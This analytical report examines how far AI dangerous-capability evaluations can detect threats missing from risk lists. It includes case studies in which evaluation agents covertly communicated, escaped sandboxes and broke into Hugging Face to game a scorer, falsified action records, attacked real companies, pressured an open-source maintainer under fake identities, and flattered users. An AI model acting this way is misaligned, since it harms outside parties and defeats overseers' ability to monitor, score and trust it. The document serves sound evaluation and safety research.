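The code also requires signatories to include open-ended testing in model evaluation, searching for unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's capabilities, and emergent properties (abilities that nobody designed). However, the stated purpose is to improve understanding of the systemic risk under assessment. An evaluator could therefore meet this requirement by exploring freely within cyber offence, without looking at anything outside the identified risks.

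The rule for release has the same limit. Providers must repeat the process until the model reaches an acceptable level of risk "across all identified risks", as CSET puts it, so a risk they failed to identify can't hold up a release.

### Measuring completeness

The largest attempt to find out how much such lists leave out is the AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT published in 2024. They searched academic databases, followed references and consulted experts to find documents that classify the risks of AI. From 43 such documents they extracted 777 risks and sorted them into seven domains and 23 subdomains. On average, a document covered 34% of the subdomains, or about eight of the 23, and the most comprehensive document covered 70%, or about 16.

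These percentages measure each document against the combined list of risks from all the documents. If some risks appear in none of them, the true coverage is lower. But the percentages also make some documents look worse than they are, because many were not meant to cover every risk. A framework for catastrophic risks has no reason to include discriminatory hiring software, yet leaving it out would lower its percentage.

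Later editions of the repository draw on 74 documents and list more than 1,700 risks. In 2025 the MIT team also added a 24th subdomain, for dangers that arise when many AI systems interact. If a document covered 16 of the original 23 subdomains but not the new one, its coverage would fall from 70% to 67% even though its text had not changed.

The 31 additional documents led to only one new subdomain, which is weak evidence that few kinds of risk remain undiscovered. It is weak because a researcher who sorts risks into an existing scheme will tend to find a place for each one, and because the documents draw on one another.

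Agreement between the companies' lists has the same weakness. Google DeepMind's four domains closely match the four specified risks in the European code, but the lists are not independent. If two teams had independently found the same four threats, the formula that Caseley and colleagues used for hazards would give a total of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, meaning that no threats were missing. However, Google DeepMind added manipulation about two months after the European Commission published the code, and its framework cites those of Anthropic and OpenAI among the work that informed it. Employees of all three companies also co-wrote the 2023 paper on dangerous capabilities, so the lists probably share blind spots.

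### Arguing that a list is long enough

Anthropic has explicitly tried to defend the completeness of one of its lists. Its August 2026 risk report lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe. They include deliberately doing poor safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, escaping to outside computers, and undermining decisions in major governments.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, explains that Anthropic divides the total risk into three parts: misalignment that arises naturally and does harm through the eight pathways, misalignment that arises naturally but does harm in some other way, and misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. The second is a residual category of the kind Kaplan and Garrick proposed. Anthropic judges it to be low, and the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient" is meant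 to support that judgment. The commentary describes the argument as unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and these were the ones it found.

Mowshowitz objects more specifically that Anthropic considered its defences with the eight pathways in mind, so its success in dealing with them is weak evidence that it could deal with a ninth. The argument borrows from machine learning, where researchers keep back part of their data as a "held-out test set" because a model's success on examples it has already seen reveals little about how it will do on new ones. The objection is strong for a safeguard built against a single pathway, but weaker for broad protections, such as restricting what a model can reach, which may also stop threats that nobody foresaw.

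Outside reviewers can test such arguments. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the evaluation organisation METR, examined a different part of Anthropic's February report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote.

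Between February and August, Anthropic kept essentially the same eight pathways but raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In effect, it changed a parameter but not the structure. Mowshowitz doubts that the structure fits what happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Most of the harm there was a side effect of the models' attempt to cheat on a test, whereas Anthropic's threat model focuses on harm that a model intends.

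## What does a suite of named tests say about unlisted threats?

Suppose a model fails every dangerous task in its evaluation suite, and its developer concludes that it isn't dangerous. This conclusion depends on the three premises that Barnett and Thiergart identified: the list of threats is complete, the proxy tasks are valid (a model that can carry out a listed threat can also do the proxy task for it), and elicitation is adequate (a model that can do a proxy task does it in the test). If all three are true, the conclusion follows, because a dangerous model would have succeeded at one of the tasks. But if each premise has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 0.9³, or about 73%. This chance can never be higher than that of the least certain premise. If there is a 30% chance of a serious gap in the list, the invented figure used in an earlier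 section, then even perfect proxies and perfect elicitation would leave a 30% chance that the argument fails. The model might still be harmless in that case, but the test results would not establish it.

### What better testing can improve

Doubt about elicitation is mostly parametric. The risk model already includes the threat and its proxy task, and evaluators are unsure only how well the AI system would do at its best. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of a score that was far too low. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting security flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software and instructions around it, and the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and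 100% with several. More test items would have made the 5% figure more precise without bringing it closer to 71%.

Repeated runs measure only how often a model succeeds under fixed conditions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question, but reached 100% on a measure that allowed for several tries. That last measure is the most relevant one for many kinds of misuse, because an attacker can often keep trying and needs only one success.

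How much elicitation is enough depends on who would use the capability. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators must get more out of the model than attackers could. Access to a version without safeguards gives evaluators an advantage, but they lose it if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them. For a model that acts on its own, evaluators would need to find the limit of its abilities, and the model may deliberately underperform. Extra training can counter this when people can supply examples of successful attacks, but they can't supply them for a kind of attack that only the model has discovered. The uncertainty here is partly structural because evaluators lack a method, which more measurements can't replace.

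The validity of a proxy is a matter of structural uncertainty, which nuclear engineers call model uncertainty. A safety argument based on a proxy holds only if success at the proxy is *necessary* for the real harm, so it fails if a dangerous AI model could do badly on the proxy.

A proxy that is too easy is a less serious problem, because it mainly causes false alarms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that models can solve some benchmarks on genetic sequences using simple features, such as a sequence's length, so a high score may not reflect skill in biology. The same review also describes how a test could lead to the more dangerous error of missing a real capability. Language models that researchers altered to remove hazardous knowledge scored lower on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of such knowledge, but the lower scores don't demonstrate that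 the capability is gone.

Better proxies can reduce this doubt. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI systems that use tools, recommends matching tasks to the individual steps of a path to harm, so that the combined results indicate whether a model could complete the path. A model's failure at one step is reassuring only if every path to the harm includes that step. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could justify this assumption for misuse if they understood the threat as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for a model acting on its own, which might take a path that no human would.

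Uncertainty about whether the list is complete is also structural, and none of these improvements affects it. To reduce it, someone has to think of a missing threat and add it to the list, or find good reason to believe that none is missing.

For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators should find every threat that malicious people could find. This standard is demanding but finite, and it is more realistic against amateurs than against a state with its own experts. In 2024 they thought evaluators were not meeting it, and called it "extremely likely that current evaluations will fail to consider important threat vectors". They also think nobody can justify claiming to have found every threat from the next generation of models acting on their own, because a model may notice opportunities that people don't. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological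 threats that human experts miss. They do not estimate how likely this is.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend all these premises, with outside experts reviewing the case. Development of high-risk systems would stop unless the experts found the premises very likely to be true. They say nobody can currently meet that standard for autonomous systems, so the rule would amount to a halt on the most capable ones. A developer who thinks a halt is too drastic could still accept the requirement to publish and defend premises, since publishing a premise doesn't commit anyone to believing it.

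### Why a safety margin may not cover an unlisted threat

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model that treats evaluation results as lower bounds. It places every danger on a single scale of severity, y. The tests at each level have a detection rate r(y), and evaluators estimate a system's danger as the highest level they detect. If the system's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that evaluators miss the crossing is:

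P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from y* to y

The integral is the total amount of effective testing between the threshold and the system's true level. Suppose the true level is 10 and the detection rate is 0.5 at every level. With a threshold of 5, the chance of a miss is exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%. It rises steeply if evaluators run out of money for new tests and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6:

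| Detection rate | Threshold | Chance of missing the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 5 | 8% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 5 | 41% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 8 | 82% |

These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is plausible because tests for the most severe dangers are often the hardest to build. Bova and colleagues also expect competition between companies to leave less time and money for such tests.

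A safety margin would help in this mathematical model. If the detection rate stays at 0.5, the estimate is about two levels below the true level on average. A developer could allow for this by adding at least two levels to every estimate, or by acting well before the threshold.

The margin works because there is only one scale. Bova and colleagues concede that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and the single-scale assumption matters most for unlisted threats. Suppose an AI system has two dangerous capabilities, network intrusion and one that nobody has listed, each with its own scale. The suite has no tests for the unlisted capability, so the detection rate for it is zero at every level and the chance of missing a crossing is exp(0), or 100%, even if two levels are added to the intrusion score.

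A margin on intrusion could still protect indirectly against an unlisted capability if the two always rose together, because acting early on one would mean acting early on both. The margin would have to be at least as large as the unlisted capability's lead, and nobody knows how large that lead might be.

Even a closely watched capability can advance faster than a reasonable margin allows for. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. UK AISI also found it a step up from earlier models. A developer who had allowed for six months of unexpected progress in cybersecurity would probably have allowed too little. Most of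 the benchmarks measured how well models exploit flaws. Attackers also need to find flaws in source code, but Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for this that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so part of this named threat had no useful score either.

### Do capabilities rise together?

Named tests may be informative about unlisted threats, because AI models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago and explained it with a general factor, a single underlying ability that affects performance on every test. If AI models have one too, low scores on hacking and biology tests would be some evidence that a model also lacks dangerous skills that nobody has tested.

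AI models that do well on one benchmark tend strongly to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was nearly as high between subjects (0.68) as within them (0.79), so a model's results in mathematics, for example, are a good guide to its results in coding.

Other studies have looked for the general factor directly, by measuring how much of the variation in scores a single dimension accounts for. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90%, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested 96 versions of recent models and found that the main dimension accounted for 74.5% of the variation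 shared by twelve benchmarks.

The link extends to at least one dangerous capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that models with high scores on general and biological benchmarks also tended to do well on laboratory-protocol tasks that could help with misuse.

One test in Zhu's study resembles the problem of an unlisted threat. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that stand in for paid professional work, a simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation.

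This prediction used information that an evaluator facing an unlisted threat would not have. When Zhu hid one of the four professional benchmarks, the other three stayed in the data, and Zhu notes that hiding all four would be a sharper test. The method also learned how the hidden benchmark relates to the others from models whose scores on it were known, but no model has a score for an unlisted threat. Zhu therefore says that a benchmark for something the existing set doesn't cover "needs an external criterion", meaning an independent measure of it.

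Part of the general factor also reflects when models were released. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so any two benchmarks will agree when they compare models released years apart. When Zhu adjusted for release dates, the main dimension's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was so small that the true drop could be zero or more than twice as large. An earlier study, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), adjusted for model size instead. Zhu reports that this lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

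Adjusting for a model's size and release date matters because a developer knows both before running any tests. If capabilities rise together mainly because newer and larger models are better at everything, the developer should already expect a new model to be more dangerous in unlisted ways. The test results add information about unlisted threats only to the extent that models of similar age and size differ in general capability.

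### Evidence of uneven skills

Other results suggest that such models can be much better at some skills than others. *ReLE* (2026) compared Chinese language models in 22 areas and found that performance in one area, such as language, poorly predicted performance in another, such as reasoning. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a programming benchmark and a benchmark of difficult general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04, despite the strong general factor. However, some of the study's correlations rest on as few as five models. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers on their easy questions came from errors in visual perception, so models that excel at advanced mathematics may still fail to count the mugs in a picture.

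Epoch AI publishes an index that summarises a model's abilities in one number, but does not claim that this number is enough. The index is based on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI says that a model's abilities probably depend on a range of skills, so one model can lead in coding and trail in another field. It also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the index despite being very capable in its own field. A specialised biological model could therefore be dangerous despite a low overall score.

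Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

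In the deep world, a dangerous skill that nobody has thought of would improve along with the model's other skills. In the contingent world, it would improve only if developers happened to train for it or for something close to it, so good results on named tests would be little evidence of whether the model had it.

Epoch AI found a hint that benchmark scores depend partly on what developers choose to train for, in a second, much weaker dimension of the scores that it named "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models scored high on tasks that involve acting on a computer, but lower on vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had focused on coding. The dimension was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence. As a better test, it suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether its scores follow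 the general trend. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in a model's training data.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that precursor capabilities could arrive at the same time as the dangerous ones if both have a common cause. A strong general factor would be such a cause. It would make named tests more informative about unlisted threats, but it could also shorten the warning those tests give.

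### How much a clean result should change a probability

Bayes' theorem shows what is at stake in this disagreement. Suppose the developer gives a 10% probability that a new model has some dangerous capability that isn't on the list. If the model lacks it, the suite raises no alarm 90% of the time. Let q be the chance of no alarm if the model has the capability. After a clean result, the probability that the model has it is:

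P(capability | no alarm) = (0.1 × q) / (0.1 × q + 0.9 × 0.9)

The answer depends entirely on q:

| Chance of no alarm if the capability is present (q) | Probability after no alarm | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 9% | 1.1% | 50% |

In the top row, models with and without the unlisted capability do equally well on the named tests, so the results leave the probability of the unlisted capability at 10%. In the bottom row, a model with the unlisted capability nearly always has a named one too, so a clean result greatly lowers that probability.

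The correlations between benchmarks roughly indicate which row is realistic. Suppose capabilities follow a bell curve across models, the top 10% on the named tests raise an alarm, and the top 10% on the unlisted capability are dangerous. If the correlation between the two is 0.73, the median that Epoch AI found, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has the unlisted danger from 10% to about 5.6%. If it is 0.48, the average after Kearns adjusted for size, the probability falls only to about 7.6%. Reaching 1.1% would require a correlation of about 0.99. On these assumptions, clean results on named tests might halve the probability of an unlisted danger, but would not come close to ruling it out.

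Even this may overstate how much the named tests reveal about unlisted threats. The benchmark correlations are between skills that people thought worth measuring, and mostly worth training for. A capability may be unlisted because it has little in common with the skills evaluators had in mind. It may also be a slight variation on a named one, in which case the correlation could be higher than 0.73. Measuring the correlation directly would require naming the threat, which would then no longer be unlisted. The closest substitute would be to leave a known threat out of the suite and see how well the other tests predict it, as Zhu did with ordinary benchmarks.

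The right-hand column of the table has become more relevant as models have improved. OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the named tests did detect a danger in that model. If capabilities rise together, this is evidence that the model is also more likely to have dangerous skills outside cybersecurity. A developer who uses the general factor to treat clean results as reassuring has to accept this inference too.

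But when the probability of some unlisted danger rises from 10% to 31%, OpenAI still doesn't know which danger it is, so it has no specific task to test or request to block. The alarm about hacking, by contrast, came with details that OpenAI can design safeguards around, such as the kinds of software the model could break into.

### When a model crosses a threshold

The safeguards that follow an alarm are often aimed at the threat that set it off. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, recommend testing a model both without its safeguards, to find out what it can do, and with them, to find out what users can get from it. The two results together suggest how widely a company can release it:

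| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, even with published weights | May be safe to release, but stronger models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe behind a controlled service, but not with published weights | Not safe to release until the safeguards improve |

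Bowen and colleagues warn that tests with safeguards on also give only a lower bound, because attackers keep finding new ways round refusals. An unlisted threat causes a further problem. Suppose a model is dangerously skilled at hacking but reliably refuses to help with it. The company would place the model in the lower left of the table and offer it through a controlled service. If the model also has an unlisted dangerous skill and agrees to use it, it belongs in the lower right. Neither kind of test would reveal this, because evaluators wrote the requests for both with hacking in mind.

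Even within a named field, refusals can be a poor guide to risk. On SPIKE-Bench, a benchmark described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, how often language models refused requests poorly predicted how risky the protein sequences they wrote were likely to be.

Protection against an unlisted threat depends on how broad the safeguards are. A filter for requests about viruses doesn't protect against a danger in another field. Training a model to refuse harmful requests in general may protect against more threats, if the harm is apparent from the request. Restricting who can use the model covers still more, because it keeps every capability away from the people it excludes, including capabilities that nobody has noticed.

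Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies because of its hacking skills, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. The restriction was a response to a named threat, but it would also have kept the general public from misusing the model in unlisted ways. It offered less protection against misuse inside those companies or harm from the model's own actions. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in chosen fields. These let many more people benefit from the model, but protection against dangers outside those fields depends on its general training and on what Anthropic notices after release.

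## How have unlisted AI dangers come to light so far?

Several AI dangers that no test was designed to detect have already surfaced, and the companies involved have published enough to compare them. In each case, it matters whether anyone had named the danger beforehand, what the test scored, who noticed the problem, and how long that took. The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

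### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. In each of its 898 tasks, the model has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It ran many copies of the models, known as agents, each in its own closed environment without internet access.

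The agents found an unintended way to leave each other messages, got out onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

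The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message, during a training run, asking for a missing file | – |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of the messages and internet access |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network during ExploitGym | A security alert went off; on-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run could continue |
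| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service that carried their messages, which crashed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
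| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A second security alert led OpenAI to investigate and stop the runs |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and disclosed this the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. By then the on-call staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board, and another team had seen similar activity a month earlier. But the leaders who handled the crash in July did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the problem as a security flaw, fixed it, and let the tests resume. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

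OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The staff had most of the facts they needed, but no agreed description of the danger that would have led them to stop.

### What the score could not reveal

ExploitGym's score depends on how many flags the agents submit. Within hours of setting up the new message board, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer checked only whether each flag was correct, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone. But some had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected a second check on how they had obtained each flag. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

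OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of this effort improved their scores. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have seen no sign of the attack. A correct flag would have counted the same whether it came from real skill, a shared trick or a stolen answer.

The tasks that the models failed were a better clue. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. Evaluators could therefore have asked in advance what a very persistent model would do with a task that had no solution. In this case, the danger arose because agents that could not solve their tasks kept looking for other ways to pass.

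The alert of 19 July came from unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not touched those systems, OpenAI might have learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine activity.

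OpenAI's logs had already recorded most of what happened. The agents' written reasoning was often frank, and some described the attack as outside the scope of their task or declined to take part. OpenAI already had software that scans such reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This result is useful, but the test was generous because OpenAI had improved the monitors used in its review with hindsight to catch this kind of behaviour. They may do less well on a danger nobody has seen yet.

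After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate of these compromises can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software used for the public version of ChatGPT. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, OpenAI added a row to the table of scenarios, but only after the accident. The new test covers one behaviour in one setting, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

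### Had people already named this threat?

A sceptic could reply that people had listed this threat years earlier. Lists by the European Commission, MIT and the AI companies already included loss of control, cyberattacks, escape to outside computers and dangers that arise when many AI systems interact.

Anthropic had even tested for escape in April, when it put Claude Mythos Preview in a closed environment and told it to try to get out. The model succeeded, and the researcher in charge found out from an unexpected email, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). Before Hugging Face knew whose agents had attacked it, it wrote that the intrusion matched an "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting.

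The reply is right about the elements of this incident. People could have foreseen it without discovering a new kind of danger, so it is poor evidence that AI systems pose dangers that humans can't imagine.

Even so, the existing tests did not necessarily cover the threat. Evaluators who test for hacking typically assume that a person might misuse the model after its release, and that the test itself is safe. The July incident involved no malicious user and no release. The test set the goal, allowed a long running time and left out safeguards, and the harm fell on a company that had nothing to do with it. Anthropic's escape test measured whether one model could get out when told to, so it could not show whether hundreds of agents would cooperate to get out without being asked.

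The gap was therefore structural, because it lay in how known dangers could connect. It was more like the foam that damaged the Space Shuttle, which engineers knew about but underrated, than a hazard nobody had thought of. People can identify a threat years before anyone tests or monitors for it.

### Incidents that Anthropic found in old records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic began the search on 23 July 2026, stopped all such evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The search covered 141,006 runs, and the incidents involved six of them.

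Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises against fictional targets. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments.

The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company whose name matched the web address of a real one. In four runs, the model could not reach its intended target, attacked the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems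 downloaded and ran it in about an hour. The model had noted early in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then concluded that the internet was not real. In a third incident, a newer research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considered these cases closer to a failure of set-up than to a failure of the models' alignment. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws to get out, while Claude used a connection that should have been closed and had been told that everything it met was simulated. This difference matters a great deal for judging the models but less for judging the tests, since the score in each exercise depended on capturing a flag and didn't show that the model had attacked a real company.

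The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach when it published had not noticed the intrusions either. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search, in July, had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and it found them in August while collecting records for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

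### An alarm at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. It was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, for 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

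In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said the behaviour went further than it had expected.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent escaped from its test environment. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Benjamin and colleagues saw the same pattern in spaceflight, where a run of successes made engineers overconfident. General security monitoring, rather than anything built to watch the evaluation, detected unusual data leaving AISI's systems. Staff contained the incident within about an hour.

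Some of the task instructions were also faulty and led agents to conclude wrongly that there was no legitimate solution. This made them more likely to look elsewhere, as happened with apparently impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But AISI says this only partly explains the behavior, because agents sometimes did the same thing even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### Flattery and code-breaking

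Unlisted dangers have also come to light outside hacking tests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. Users complained publicly, and the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI released an update that made a model sycophantic, or too eager to please its users. OpenAI's published rules for its models already warned against sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. The test results were good, and users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the trial. It later said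 it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

User ratings were misleading here, since people often enjoy flattery and may reward it. OpenAI thought that training the model partly on users' approval had contributed to the problem. The case is much milder than the threats in the companies' frameworks, so it provides little evidence about how well evaluators catch catastrophic threats.

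Code-breaking came to light through research. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two methods of protecting data. One attack significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affects any system now in use.

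Whether the lists already covered this threat depends on how broadly one reads them. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and so none for code-breaking. OpenAI and Google DeepMind list cyberattacks, which could include code-breaking, but a test of whether a model can find software flaws may not measure the mathematical skill needed to attack a cipher.

This is also the only case in which people found the danger before anything went wrong. Even so, Anthropic had announced the model in April, more than three months before it published the attacks. The model presumably had the skill from the start, before anyone tested for it.

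### How long it took

| Case | What the test scored | What gave the danger away | Delay before the developer or evaluator understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Success at hacking tasks | Security alerts, a crash and the victim's investigation | Ten weeks from the first message; nine days from the break-in |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Success at hacking tasks | A search of old records after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about seven months |
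| AISI | Success at hacking tasks | A security alert about outgoing data | About three days |
| GPT-4o | Quality, safety and users' approval | Users' complaints | About three days |

The length of the delays depended on whether anyone was watching and understood what they saw. AISI had a general alarm and acted on it at once, and GPT-4o had a huge number of users who could notice a problem. Anthropic had complete records of its incidents but no reason to read them until another company's models caused a similar incident. OpenAI's alarms worked, but it lost weeks because the people who saw them did not recognise what they meant.

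### The cases that nobody noticed

Somebody noticed each of these cases and chose to publish it. They show that tests can miss dangers outside their threat models, but they can't be used to estimate what share of such dangers people eventually find, because nobody can count the ones that remain hidden. A developer that keeps poor records or doesn't disclose its incidents would not appear here.

The cases also do not provide a general rate. Anthropic's first search found trouble in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found it in about one in 12. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but AISI had given its agents open internet access, and most of Anthropic's runs probably had none. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, where developers' safeguards are normally switched on. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

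Conspicuous incidents are also easier to find. OpenAI's agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files and crashed the service they were using. A single agent that worked quietly would have left much less evidence. Some evidence may also be unreliable. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it studied had falsified the record of an action. The cases it found were small, obvious experiments intended to fool the automated scorer, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. The records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR warned that the model had made mistakes, and that METR might not have noticed if the model had misled it.

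Most of these cases also involve things that models did, which leave traces in logs or in the outside world, but a dangerous skill leaves no trace if nobody has asked a model to use it. Even a perfect search of past records would not have found Claude Mythos Preview's skill at code-breaking before researchers gave the model a cipher to attack.

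## Can open-ended testing find dangers nobody specified?

Researchers found Claude's code-breaking skill by looking for it, but most of the other dangers in the previous section surfaced through alarms, complaints or damage. Open-ended testing means searching for capabilities and behaviours that nobody expected, instead of scoring a model on a fixed list of tasks. Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure how well such searches work. Some forecast how a model will behave after its release and then check the forecast. Others hide a flaw in a model and see whether testers who don't know what it is can find it.

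### Replaying real conversations through a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They start with real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, pick one of the user's messages at random and delete everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, which the user never sees.

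An automated auditor reads these replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. If it finds one that matters, the researchers add it to their list and write instructions that let an AI grader recognise it. They then stop changing the instructions and count the replies that the grader flags. If it flags 20 in 100,000, they forecast that the released model will misbehave in this way in 0.02% of its replies. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations.

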